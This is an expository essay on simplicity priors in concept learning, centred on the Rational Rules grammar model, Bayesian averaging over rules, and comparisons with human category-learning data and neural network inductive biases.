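# Simplicity priors over compositional rules as models of concept learning and neural network generalisation

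## Concepts, rules and the need for an inductive bias

Concept learning is the process by which a person, animal or machine learns which objects belong to a category, usually after seeing only some of them. One account in cognitive science, the probabilistic language of thought, holds that people learn concepts by inferring rules. On this account, people combine a small vocabulary of features and logical operators into expressions such as "large and not red", weigh them against the examples roughly as probability theory prescribes, and favour the short ones. Theorists express this preference as a prior, the probability of each rule before the learner has seen any examples.

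Artificial neural networks contain no such expressions, yet they too tend towards simple functions. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that language models favour simple number sequences over complex ones, even before training, when their weights are random. Whether a prior designed to describe people also predicts what a network does with a new object depends on exactly what one uses the prior to predict.

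### Sixteen objects and 65,536 concepts

A concept here is a set of objects, or equivalently the function that gives "yes" for every object in the set and "no" for every other. The simplest case to study has objects with a few two-valued features. For example, drawings that vary in colour, shape, size and position can be written as four binary digits, so that 0100 has the value 1 on the second feature and 0 on the rest. There are 2⁴ = 16 such objects. A concept can assign yes or no to each of them independently, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts.

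A learner now sees nine of the sixteen objects with their labels. The psychologists Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer devised a much-studied set of this kind in 1978, and *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) uses it as its worked example. Five objects belong to the concept (0001, 0101, 0100, 0010 and 1000) and four do not (0011, 1001, 1110 and 1111). The labels do not determine whether the other seven objects belong, so 2⁷ = 128 concepts still fit.

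Of the 128 surviving concepts, 64 include the unseen object 0000 and 64 leave it out, and the same holds for each of the other six unseen objects. More data of the same kind would not help, because even after fifteen labels two concepts survive, and they disagree about the one remaining object. The "no free lunch" theorems generalise this count. As Goldblum and colleagues recount, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is exactly 50% when averaged over all possible yes/no problems.

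Most of the 128 concepts may seem too silly for anyone to entertain, but a psychologist has to explain why. *The Search for Simplicity* (Chater, 1999) argues that the intuition that some patterns are sensible and others absurd is itself a product of the mind, so psychologists cannot take it for granted. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another when both fit the data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid, one learner might think of the number line and guess that "3,4 -> 5" is valid too, while another might guess "3,4 -> 3" because it looks more like the original.

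A bias can exclude some hypotheses or prefer some over others. A learner that considers only conjunctions, such as "feature 1 is 0 and feature 3 is 0", cannot represent the concept in the running case. Every feature takes both values among the five members, so the only conjunction that covers all five is the empty one, which also covers the four non-members. The online textbook ArtInt contrasts such a restriction with the bias of decision-tree learning, where a tree can represent any Boolean function but the learner prefers functions with smaller trees. A simplicity prior likewise ranks all hypotheses without excluding any.

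### Bayes' rule and averaging over hypotheses

Bayes' rule turns such a ranking into degrees of belief. Write h for a hypothesis, here a candidate concept or a rule that defines one, and d for the data. Then

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h′ and only serves to make the results add up to 1. P(h) is the prior. P(d | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if h were true, and P(h | d), the posterior, is the degree of belief in h once the data are in. OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, illustrates the rule with grey clouds on a summer day. Sunshine has a high prior but makes grey clouds unlikely; a forest fire would explain them but seldom happens; rain does tolerably well on both counts and wins.

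If labels are always correct, each of the 128 surviving concepts has a likelihood of 1 and every other concept has a likelihood of 0. The posterior is then the prior, rescaled over the surviving concepts. With a flat prior, each unseen object has a probability of 64/128 of belonging to the concept, so the learner has learned nothing about it. Anything the learner concludes about 0000 therefore comes from the prior.

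A Bayesian learner can judge whether a new object belongs to a concept without having to settle on one hypothesis, by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include the object. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* tested this averaging with a game in which eight people saw examples of an unknown set of numbers below 100 and rated which other numbers belonged. After the single example 16, ratings were graded, with 8 somewhat higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, ratings fell off smoothly with distance from the examples. Averaging produces all three patterns because the result is graded when many hypotheses share the posterior and looks like an all-or-none rule when one hypothesis holds nearly all of it. The averaging model accounted for 91%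 of the variance in the ratings, against 47% for a version that picked the single most specific rule.

### Description length as a prior

The remaining step is to choose the prior. A rule is a formula or program that defines a concept, and its extension is the set of objects it picks out. Differently worded rules can have the same extension. A description language consists of the parts used to build rules and the ways of combining them. The proposed prior gives a rule whose length in that language is L bits a probability of 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves the probability.

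The choice of 2^(−L) comes from coding theory. Suppose each rule is written as a string of 0s and 1s, and no string is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where a rule ends. The Kraft inequality then guarantees that the values 2^(−L) for all the strings sum to at most 1, as probabilities must. Conversely, *Minimum Encoding Approaches for Predictive Modeling* (2013) explains that one can read any probability distribution P as a code in which an item x takes −log₂ P(x) bits, so more probable items have shorter codes.

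Bayes' rule now has a second reading. The most probable hypothesis is the one that maximises P(d | h) × P(h). Taking logarithms and reversing the sign, it is the one that minimises

−log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(d | h).

The first term is the length of the hypothesis, and the second is the length of the data when encoded using the hypothesis. The principle of minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total. Grünwald (2004) explains it in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, describe the same total as the length of a message. The sender and receiver both have the inputs, and the sender transmits a model and then the labels, encoded using that model.

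A toy code illustrates the trade-off between a rule's length and its accuracy on the nine labelled drawings. A rule is a row of tests joined by "and" or "or", with "and" binding more tightly. Each test takes 3 bits (two to name one of four features, one for its value). After each test, 1 bit encodes "stop" or "go on", and after "go on" another encodes "and" or "or". The rule "feature 1 is 0" then takes 4 bits and mislabels two of the nine objects, 1000 and 0011. The rule "features 1 and 3 are both 0, or features 2 and 4 are both 0" takes 19 bits and mislabels none. If any label is wrong with probability 1/10, encoding the nine labels takes 7.7 bits under the short rule and 1.4 under the long one, for totals of 11.7 and 20.4. The short rule is therefore favoured by odds of about 400 to 1, despite its two exceptions.

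More evidence can reverse this result. If the learner goes through the same nine objects three times, with the same labels, and counts every presentation as fresh evidence, the exceptions add three times as many bits. The totals become 27.1 bits for the short rule and 23.1 bits for the long rule, so the long rule is now ahead. A simplicity prior of this kind therefore penalises length but does not always select the shortest rule, because enough evidence can outweigh the penalty.

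The toy code also leaves "feature 3 is 0" tied with "feature 1 is 0". The two rules are equally short and have two exceptions each, but they disagree about four of the seven unseen objects. The table shows what these two rules and the long one imply, then the average over five rules (the long one and the four of the form "feature i is 0"), weighted by their posteriors after one pass. The last column gives the proportion of human judgements that placed the object with the members, from a 1994 replication of the experiment whose data Goodman and colleagues reprint.

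| Unseen object | Feature 1 is 0 | Feature 3 is 0 | Long rule | Average of five rules | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | in | in | in | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0110 | in | out | out | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 1100 | out | in | out | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 0111 | in | out | out | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 1101 | out | in | out | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 1010 | out | out | in | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 1011 | out | out | out | 0.01 | 0.20 |

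Five hand-picked rules reproduce the order of the human judgements, though people are less extreme. No single rule in the table could do that.

All these lengths are relative to one small invented language. Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to remove that dependence. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x in some general-purpose programming language. Few objects have a short program, because there are few short programs. By a bound that Goldblum and colleagues cite, at most one string in 512 can be compressed by ten bits or more. No procedure computes K in general. One can only approach it from above, since the length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound on K(x).

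K is attractive because of the invariance theorem, which states that changing the programming language alters K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every x. For large objects the constant hardly matters. But Chater warns that it may be very large, and listing which of sixteen objects belong to a concept takes only 16 bits, so a constant of even a few dozen bits would outweigh any difference in complexity between two such concepts. Studies of small concepts therefore choose a description language and measure length in it, and their results depend on that choice.

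Setting the prior to 2^(−L) makes the shortest total description the most probable by construction, so it gives no reason to think that short hypotheses tend to be true. Chater makes the stronger claim that simplicity does pick out the most likely explanation, assuming that computable probabilities govern the data. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, add the condition that, roughly, the data must look like a typical random outcome of each hypothesis under consideration, and each hypothesis like a typical draw from the prior. People also cannot be finding the shortest description in general. Chater gives the example of a row of black and white squares that spells out π in binary, which a short program can generate but which looks like noise to everyone.

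### Neural networks in outline

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. A network for the drawings would have four input units, one per feature, some units in between, and an output unit whose signal is read as yes or no. The weights start at random values, and gradient descent then adjusts them to reduce the error on the labelled examples. For every weight, the training program computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times.

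Once the network fits the nine labels, it also classifies the other seven drawings, because it produces an output for any input. Its outputs therefore match one of the 128 concepts, though nobody wrote a rule into it or specified a prior. Its inductive bias lies in the arrangement of the units, the random starting weights and the training procedure.

The transformer is the type of network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols). Through a mechanism called attention, each position in the sequence can draw on information from other positions, with weightings that depend on the content. Developers train language models to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. Griffiths and colleagues describe in-context learning, an ability that results from this training. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, the model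 carries out a new task of the same kind without any change to its weights. A language model can therefore receive the nine labelled drawings either as training data that change its weights or as text in its prompt, and its inductive bias is not guaranteed to be the same in both cases.

### Three kinds of prediction

A simplicity prior can predict how hard a concept is to learn, which of several fitting rules a learner adopts, and how the learner's judgements about unseen objects vary in degree. Researchers have cited all three kinds of prediction as support for such priors, but success at one is not evidence of success at the others.

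The classic evidence on difficulty comes from a 1961 experiment by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins, which compared six types of concept over three two-valued features, each with four members and four non-members. Type I depends on one feature. Type II requires two features to match. Type VI includes an object when an even number of its features have the value 1, and no simple rule even approximates it. People made fewest errors on type I, more on type II, more again on types III, IV and V, which did not differ reliably, and most on type VI. In 2000, Jacob Feldman found that Boolean complexity, the number of feature mentions in the shortest "and/or/not" formula for a concept, predicts difficulty well over a much wider range of concepts. But three two-valued features give only eight objects, and the 1961 design labels all eight, which leaves no unseen object on which to test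 generalisation. A learner who used no rules, but memorised each object and sometimes confused it with objects that differ in one feature, would also struggle with type VI, because those objects always have the opposite label.

To find out which rule a learner has adopted, an experimenter needs objects on which the candidate rules disagree. In the running example, the long rule includes 1010, while the rules about features 1 and 3 both exclude it. People classified it as a member only 32% of the time, which suggests that they did not generally adopt the long rule. The time they took to learn the nine labels would not have shown this.

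Graded judgements are weaker evidence for rules than they may seem, because similarity to remembered examples also produces them. A group average also doesn't show how certain each person was. The 0.56 for 0110 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that a little over half the participants were sure of a rule that includes the object and the rest were sure of one that excludes it. Goodman and colleagues point out that both explanations predict the same average, and they favour the second, in which each person ends up with one or a few rules drawn at random according to the posterior. The same problem arises with networks. One trained network gives a single set of yes-or-no answers for the seven drawings, so an experimenter can get a figure comparable to the 0.56 only by training many copies from different random weights and counting how many include 0110.

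## How a probabilistic grammar yields a preference for short rules

In the toy code for the nine drawings, each test took 3 bits and each continuation one or two more, numbers chosen only for convenience. Goodman and colleagues derive a rule's prior probability from a probabilistic grammar, a set of random choices that can generate every rule in the description language. A long rule takes more choices than a short one, and each choice multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so long rules are usually improbable. Their model, called Rational Rules, combines this prior with an allowance for mislabelled examples, and predicts by averaging over rules. For group averages, it has one free parameter, which controls how readily the learner treats an example as an exception.

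### Generating a rule

A context-free grammar starts from a placeholder and replaces placeholders with longer expressions until none is left. Each permitted replacement is a production. "Context-free" means that the options for a placeholder never depend on what surrounds it. With four two-valued features, the grammar that Goodman and colleagues print amounts to this:

| Placeholder | Permitted replacements |
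|---|---|
| Alternatives | "(Conditions) or Alternatives"; "false" |
| Conditions | "Feature and Conditions"; "true" |
| Feature | Value of feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| Value of feature i | "feature i is 1"; "feature i is 0" |

A finished rule is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and". Logicians call this disjunctive normal form. The words "true" and "false" only mark the ends of the lists, since "X and true" and "X or false" both mean X. Goodman and colleagues compare the rule to a dictionary entry with several senses, where an object belongs to the concept if it satisfies every condition of at least one sense.

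The grammar can produce a rule for each of the 65,536 concepts, because a rule can describe each drawing in the set by its four feature values and join the descriptions with "or".

Goodman and colleagues work with the short and the long rule from the toy code. D1 is "feature 1 is 0", with two exceptions among the nine labelled drawings, and D2 is "features 1 and 3 are both 0, or features 2 and 4 are both 0", with none. The grammar produces D1 in six replacements:

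1. Alternatives becomes "(Conditions) or Alternatives".
2. The remaining Alternatives becomes "false", which leaves "(Conditions) or false".
3. Conditions becomes "Feature and Conditions".
4. The remaining Conditions becomes "true", which leaves "(Feature and true) or false".
5. Feature becomes "Value of feature 1".
6. That becomes "feature 1 is 0".

Deriving D2 takes seventeen choices. Three are for the list of alternatives, which continues twice and then stops. Six are for the lists of conditions inside the two alternatives, which together continue four times and stop twice. The other eight name four features and give each a value. Each finished formula has only one derivation, apart from the order in which one fills the placeholders, so the formula has the same probability as its derivation.

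### From choices to a prior

Suppose every option for a placeholder is equally likely. Continuing a list and stopping it then each have probability 1/2, each feature has probability 1/4, and each value has probability 1/2. The probability of a rule is the product of the probabilities of the choices in its derivation, which is 2⁻⁷ for D1 and 2⁻²¹ for D2. This is the 2^(−L) prior again, where L is the number of bits needed to encode those choices, so D1 is 7 bits long and D2 is 21. Each further condition adds 4 bits, and each further alternative adds 2 bits plus those of its conditions.

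Different production probabilities would give different penalties. If lists of alternatives nearly always stopped early while lists of conditions continued about half the time, the prior would penalise "or" much more than "and". Goodman and colleagues saw no principled way to choose the values, and fixing them would also prevent a learner from discovering better ones. They therefore treat all possible values as equally plausible and average the prior over them.

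For a placeholder with two options, let τ be the unknown probability of the first. A derivation that uses the first option m times and the second n times contributes τ^m (1 − τ)^n, and averaging over all values of τ gives

∫₀¹ τ^m (1 − τ)^n dτ = m! n! / (m + n + 1)!

For k options used n₁, …, n_k times, the same calculation gives

(k − 1)! × n₁! × … × n_k! / (n₁ + … + n_k + k − 1)!

Goodman and colleagues write this factor as a ratio of beta functions, β(n₁ + 1, …, n_k + 1) / β(1, …, 1). The beta function β(c₁, …, c_k) is Γ(c₁) × … × Γ(c_k) / Γ(c₁ + … + c_k), where Γ(c) is (c − 1)! for positive whole numbers. A rule's prior is the product of these factors, one for each placeholder.

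There is a way to get the same numbers without integrals. Go through the derivation one choice at a time, and give each option the probability

(1 + times used so far) / (k + choices made so far at this placeholder).

D1 continues its list of alternatives once and then stops. Continuing has probability 1/2. Stopping then has probability 1/3, because continuing has already been used once and stopping has not been used. The product is 1/6, which matches the integral. The table lists all the factors for both rules.

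| Placeholder | Choices in D1 | Factor | Choices in D2 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | continue 1, stop 1 | 1/6 | continue 2, stop 1 | 1/12 |
| Conditions | continue 1, stop 1 | 1/6 | continue 4, stop 2 | 1/105 |
| Feature | feature 1 once | 1/4 | each feature once | 1/840 |
| Values | one 0 | 1/2 | a 0 for each of four features | 1/16 |
| Prior | | 1/288 | | 1/16,934,400 |

So the prior is about 3.5 × 10⁻³ for D1 and 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ for D2. Goodman and colleagues give the same figure for D2 but 1.7 × 10⁻³ for D1, which is half the product of their own factors. This looks like a slip, and the posterior probabilities they report, discussed below, fit the larger value better.

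Before the learner sees any examples, D1 is therefore 58,800 times as probable as D2. With equal and fixed production probabilities, the ratio would have been 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Most of the difference comes from naming features. Naming four different features has probability 1/840 here, against 1/256 under fixed probabilities, because each naming makes the features not yet named less likely. The choices to continue or stop a list of conditions have the opposite effect. For n conditions in a single alternative, their combined probability is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which shrinks more slowly than repeated halving. Both departures are consistent with Goodman and colleagues' description of the prior as falling "roughly exponentially" with the number of symbols.

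### Exceptions and the outlier parameter

Rational Rules can keep D1 as a candidate, even though D1 is not perfectly accurate, because it assumes that each example has probability e^(−b) of being an outlier that no rule should have to explain. This probability falls as b grows, from 0.37 at b = 1 to 0.0025 at b = 6.

The likelihood follows from adding up every way in which examples could be outliers. If a rule misclassifies an example, that example must be an outlier, which contributes a factor of e^(−b). If the rule classifies it correctly, the example may be an outlier or not, and the two probabilities e^(−b) and 1 − e^(−b) add up to 1. For a rule that misclassifies Q examples, the whole sum therefore reduces to

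P(d | h) ∝ e^(−bQ).

Each exception divides a rule's odds by e^b. In the toy code, a label was wrong one time in ten, so each exception divided the odds by 9, which corresponds to a b of about 2.2.

This likelihood applies only to the labels. In the 2007 conference version, Goodman and colleagues explicitly assume that the concept does not affect which objects the learner sees. The likelihood therefore does not favour rules for covering few objects. If the positive examples were instead drawn from the concept's members, a rule that covers few objects would make each example more probable, and the learner would favour restrictive rules over general ones. The 2008 paper mentions this variant as an extension that would allow learning from positive examples alone.

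### When the long rule overtakes the short one

With Bayes' rule, the posterior odds of D2 against D1 are

(1/58,800) × e^(2b),

since D1 has two exceptions and D2 has none. The odds are even when 2b equals the natural logarithm of 58,800, which is 10.98. D2 therefore overtakes D1 at b ≈ 5.5, where the learner expects about one example in 240 to be an outlier.

As in the toy code, repetition favours the long rule, because going through the drawings N times has the same effect as multiplying b by N. At b = 1, D1 still leads by 2.7 to 1 after five passes, but D2 leads by 2.8 to 1 after six. Goodman and colleagues use this equivalence between repetition and a larger b to represent training, with low b for early learning and high b for late learning.

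They list the most probable formulas at two values of b. The middle column of the table below shows how many labelled drawings each rule misclassifies, and a dash means the formula is not on their list.

| Rule | Exceptions | Posterior, b = 1 | Posterior, b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is 0 (D1) | 2 | 0.234 | 0.027 |
| Feature 3 is 0 | 2 | 0.234 | 0.027 |
| Feature 4 is 0 | 3 | 0.086 | – |
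| Feature 2 is 0 | 4 | 0.031 | – |
| Features 1 and 3 are 0, or features 2 and 4 are 0 (D2) | 0 | – | 0.059 |
| Features 1 and 4 are 0, or feature 3 is 0 | 1 | – | 0.005 |

At b = 1 the four single-feature rules have the same prior, so their posteriors differ only because they have different numbers of exceptions. Each additional exception should divide the posterior by e, about 2.72, and the listed values fall by about that factor. D2 is too improbable to appear in the list, since D1 is about 8,000 times more probable. At b = 6 the order is reversed, as expected from the calculation.

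At b = 6, the factors above imply that D2 should be 2.77 times as probable as D1, but the listed values give a ratio of about 2.2. (With the printed prior of 1.7 × 10⁻³ for D1, the ratio would be 5.5, which is even further off.) Rounding cannot explain the difference, because with three decimal places the true ratio could be at most about 2.25. The discrepancy has to do with the grammar itself.

### Reusing a feature

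Rules with the same number of tests can have different priors. If D2 is changed so that feature 1 appears in both alternatives and feature 2 in neither, it becomes "features 1 and 3 are both 0, or features 1 and 4 are both 0". The rule keeps the same shape, but its prior rises from 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of 8/3.

The increase comes from two choices, the feature and its value. Once the rule has used feature 1, naming it again is twice as likely as naming any particular unused feature, which doubles the prior. The value contributes the remaining factor of 4/3, because "0" has already been used once with feature 1 and so has probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 for either value of a new feature. If the second mention of feature 1 required the value 1 instead, the prior would still be higher than D2's, but only by a factor of 4/3.

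Psychologists use the term selective attention for people's tendency to rely on as few features as will classify acceptably well. Some models of category learning, such as one called SUSTAIN, represent it by attaching an attention weight to each feature. Rational Rules has no such weights. Its counterpart is what the learner comes to believe about the unknown production probabilities. With four features, the expected probability of naming a given feature, once the learner has settled on a formula, is

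(1 + mentions of that feature) / (4 + mentions of all features).

Under D1 this is 2/5 for feature 1 and 1/5 for each of the others, whereas all four started at 1/4. Averaging these values over the posterior shows which features matter to the learner. For the nine drawings at b = 1, Goodman and colleagues find that features 1 and 3 get most of the weight, followed by feature 4 and then feature 2. The features rank in the same order by how well each alone predicts the labels.

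A learner with this prior ignores features mainly because mentioning them makes rules longer, and less because the prior favours reusing features. Adding "and feature 3 is 0" to D1 divides its prior by 20, whereas repeating a feature raises the prior only by a factor of 8/3. The preference for reuse decides between rules of similar length. It does not carry attention over from one concept to the next, because the averaging over production probabilities starts afresh with each concept.

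### Adding to the primitives

Goodman and colleagues propose, but do not test, a version in which a learned concept carries over to later learning by joining the grammar as a new primitive. In their example, a learner who knows that "daxes" are red squares finds it easier to learn that a "blicket" is a fuzzy dax than to learn "fuzzy red square" from scratch.

Adding a feature to the grammar can greatly change a concept's prior. Suppose that the drawings stayed the same but the concept defined by D2 became a fifth feature, which an object either has or lacks. The rule "the object has feature 5" would need only one test, and its prior would be 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/360, compared with about 1 in 17 million for D2. D1's prior would drop slightly, from 1/288 to 1/360, so the two rules would have equal priors.

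Goodman and colleagues raise a related difficulty for continuous features, where the primitives are thresholds such as "feature 1 is below 3". One can describe the same objects by two measurements or by their sum and difference, and a rule that is short in one description may be long in the other. The grammar does not determine which measurements are basic, so the modeller has to choose them, ideally using separate evidence about how people perceive the objects.

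The operators are open to revision too. A grammar inspired by an earlier model, RULEX, writes a rule as a list of conditions followed by exceptions. It needs three tests for "feature 1 is 0, unless features 3 and 4 are both 1". The "or" over "and" grammar needs four, because its formula repeats feature 1. Goodman and colleagues say they chose their grammar for ease of exposition and do not claim it is the correct one. A companion chapter, *Compositionality in rational analysis* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008), argues more generally that a learner can suitably assign probabilities to structured expressions generated by a formal grammar. The same method can cover concepts that depend on relations between objects, such as "a poison is something that injures an organism when it gets inside one", if relational primitives and another quantifier are added to the grammar.

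### From formulas to concepts and graded judgements

The grammar assigns probabilities to infinitely many formulas, but the drawings allow only 65,536 concepts. Many formulas therefore define the same concept, and a concept's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the formulas that define it.

This matters a good deal for D2. Swapping the two tests within either alternative, or swapping the alternatives themselves, gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 orderings, which the grammar treats as separate formulas with a prior of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ each. D1 has only one test, so it can't be reordered. Both rules also have padded versions. For D1, one is "feature 1 is 0 and feature 1 is 0", whose prior of 1/2,160 is more than an eighth of D1's own.

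Counting D2's eight orderings together lowers the value of b at which D2 overtakes D1 from about 5.5 to about 4.5, and including the padded versions shifts it again. The 0.059 in the table of posteriors also understates the support for D2's concept. Its ratio to D1's 0.027 is consistent with 0.059 covering only one ordering, in which case the eight together hold about 0.47 of the posterior at b = 6. A short formula can therefore be more probable than any single wording of a longer rule, even when the longer rule's concept is more probable overall.

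Predictions depend only on these sums, because Rational Rules averages over hypotheses as Tenenbaum's model of the number game does, and strict rules again add up to graded judgements. At b = 1, the four single-feature rules hold about 0.585 of the posterior between them. Of these, the rules about features 1 and 4 include the unseen drawing 0110, and together they have 0.320. Using those four rules alone, the probability that 0110 belongs is 0.320/0.585, or 0.55. The full model gives 0.57. For 0000, which all four rules include, the four alone give 1 and the full model gives 0.95. (In computing the published predictions, Goodman and colleagues assumed that half of all learners look for a rule for the five members and half for a rule for the other four drawings.)

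The model also gives graded judgements for drawings whose labels the learner has already seen. Both 0101 and 0010 were labelled "member", but the full model gives 0.81 for the first and 0.61 for the second. The two leading rules, about features 1 and 3, both include 0101, but the rule about feature 3 excludes 0010 and treats it as an outlier. Psychologists call such differences typicality, and many took them as evidence against definitions, since an object either meets a definition or doesn't. Rational Rules produces them from definitions because the learner is unsure which definition is right. Its predictions are close to people's judgements of these drawings, although similarity-based models also do well.

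### Searching an infinite set of rules

No computer can add up infinitely many formulas, so Goodman and colleagues approximate the sums by a random walk through the formulas, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. The program holds one formula at a time, together with its derivation. At each step it does the following:

1. It picks one of the placeholders in the derivation at random.
2. It deletes everything that grew from that placeholder and grows a replacement by random choices from the same grammar, using any convenient fixed production probabilities.
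3. It moves to the new formula with a certain probability, and otherwise stays where it is.

Write T for the old derivation and T′ for the new one, |T| for the number of placeholders in T, and σ(T) for the probability of T under the fixed production probabilities. The probability of moving is the smaller of 1 and

[P(d | T′) / P(d | T)] × [P(T′) / P(T)] × [|T| / |T′|] × [σ(T) / σ(T′)].

The first two ratios compare the posteriors of the two formulas. The other two correct for the fact that random regrowth reaches some formulas more easily than others. With these corrections, the share of time the walk spends at each formula approaches that formula's posterior probability as the walk gets longer. The unwieldy sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels from the ratios, so it never has to be computed.

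Suppose the current formula is D1 and the program picks its Feature placeholder. If the replacement is "feature 3 is 0", which has the same prior and the same number of exceptions, the program always moves, provided the fixed probabilities treat all the features alike. If the replacement is "feature 4 is 0", which has one more exception, the program moves with probability e^(−b), which is 0.37 at b = 1 but 0.0025 at b = 6. A strict learner (high b) therefore gets stuck more easily, and a long rule such as D2 has to grow piece by piece or appear in one lucky replacement.

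Goodman and colleagues ran each simulation for 30,000 steps and averaged five runs for most results. They checked several results with a different method, sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a set of formulas and revises it as examples arrive. They note that this resembles a person testing hypotheses one after another, and suggest exploring the resemblance in later work. They use the random walk to compute what an ideal learner would conclude, and do not claim that people find rules this way.

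### The productions missing from the printed grammar

In a footnote to *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) report that they reran the 2008 experiments with a software package called Fleet and could replicate the results only after adding productions, marked "top", to the printed grammar. These productions apply at the start of each list and force a rule to have at least one alternative, and every alternative to have at least one condition. Marinescu and colleagues, including Griffiths, who also co-wrote the 2008 paper, infer that the original model contained something equivalent that was left out of the diagram for brevity.

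The arithmetic of the running example supports them. In the printed grammar, the list of alternatives can be empty, which gives the rule "false". No drawing satisfies that rule, and its prior is 1/2. It misclassifies all five members, but at b = 1 five exceptions reduce its likelihood by a factor of only e⁵, about 148. The empty rule would then be about seven times as probable as D1 and would head the list of posteriors, but the list does not include it. The rule "true", which includes every drawing, would also rank above D1.

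With the "top" productions, the prior is 1/32 for D1 and 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ for D2. D2 then overtakes D1 at b ≈ 5.6 instead of 5.5. At b = 6, D2 is 2.15 times as probable as D1, which matches the ratio of the published values, 0.059 and 0.027, to within rounding. The grammar in the 2007 conference paper by Goodman and colleagues does not allow empty lists and yields the same two priors, which also suggests that the omission was a matter of presentation.

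The repair leaves the bonus for reusing a feature at exactly 8/3, but it changes how strongly the prior favours "and" over "or". In the printed grammar, a rule with four tests on different features joined by "and" has 105 times the prior of one with four such tests joined by "or". With the "top" productions, the ratio is 2.5. Two such rules can describe complementary sets of objects. For example, the objects that fail "all four features are 0" are those that satisfy "feature 1 is 1, or feature 2 is 1, or feature 3 is 1, or feature 4 is 1". Which of the two sets counted as the concept would make a large difference to a learner under the printed grammar, but it makes only a small difference under the grammar that reproduces the published results.

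## How well the grammar prior fits human learners

Goodman and colleagues built Rational Rules to describe how people learn concepts, and first tested it against published experiments. The oldest is the 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. Its six types cover every way to divide the eight objects into two sets of four, not counting divisions that differ only by renaming features or values. In the table, "mentions" means Boolean complexity, and the last column gives the error rates Goodman and colleagues derived from their model at b = 3.

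| Type | Members | Rule in words | Mentions | Useful one-feature rules | Predicted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | Feature 1 is 0 | 1 | One, no exceptions | 0% |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | Features 1 and 2 match | 4 | None | 17% |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | Features 1 and 3 are 0, or feature 2 is 0 and feature 3 is 1 | 4 | Two, two exceptions each | 24% |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | At least two features are 0 | 5 | Three, two exceptions each | 24% |
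| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | Feature 1 is 0, but with 111 in place of 011 | 6 | One, two exceptions | 25% |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | An even number of features are 1 | 10 | None | 48% |

People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III to V together, then type VI. Feldman's Boolean complexity does well across a wider range of concepts, but here it correctly predicts only that type I is easiest and type VI hardest. A strict count gives types II and III four variable mentions each, although people find type II easier. It also gives different counts for types III, IV and V, which people find about equally hard.

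Rational Rules reproduces the human order mainly because of how well one-feature rules fit each type, and the length of the perfect rules has little to do with it. Its error rates for types III, IV and V are all close to 25%, the rate for a one-feature rule with two exceptions among eight objects. With three features and the "top" productions, the perfect rule for type III is about 4,000 times less probable a priori than "feature 1 is 0", even counting all eight of its orderings together. At b = 3, two exceptions divide a rule's odds by only about 400, so the model still relies mostly on one-feature rules. Type II has no useful one-feature rule, so the perfect rule competes mainly with two-feature approximations, and errors fall to 17%.

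On this account, the order should change when b is low and accuracy counts for less. At b = 1, type II is indeed harder for the model than types III, IV and V. Goodman and colleagues point out that people show the same reversal when the features are hard to perceive separately, as Nosofsky and Palmeri found in 1996, and that rhesus monkeys show it too. Goodman and colleagues leave open whether the model's reversal has the same cause or matches by coincidence.

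### Prototypes and stored examples

Two families of models classify objects without rules. In a prototype model, the learner forms an idea of the typical member and accepts whatever is close to it. In an exemplar model, the learner remembers the examples and compares each new object with all of them.

Exemplar models can explain both the usual human order, in which type II is easier than type IV, and its inversion. Suppose that each mismatching feature cuts the similarity between two objects to a quarter, and that the learner accepts an object with a probability equal to the members' share of its total similarity to the eight examples. The average error rate is then 32% on type II and 25% on type IV, which is the inverted order. But type II does not depend on feature 3. If the learner shifts attention from that feature to the other two, so that a mismatch on either cuts similarity to an eighth,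 the error rate on type II falls to 20%. Type IV allows no such improvement because all three features matter.

John Kruschke's ALCOVE, an exemplar model built as a neural network, learns such shifts of attention. Goodman and colleagues note that it predicts the inversion when its attention learning is switched off. This gives exemplar models a natural explanation of the 1996 result, since people cannot easily shift attention among features they do not perceive separately.

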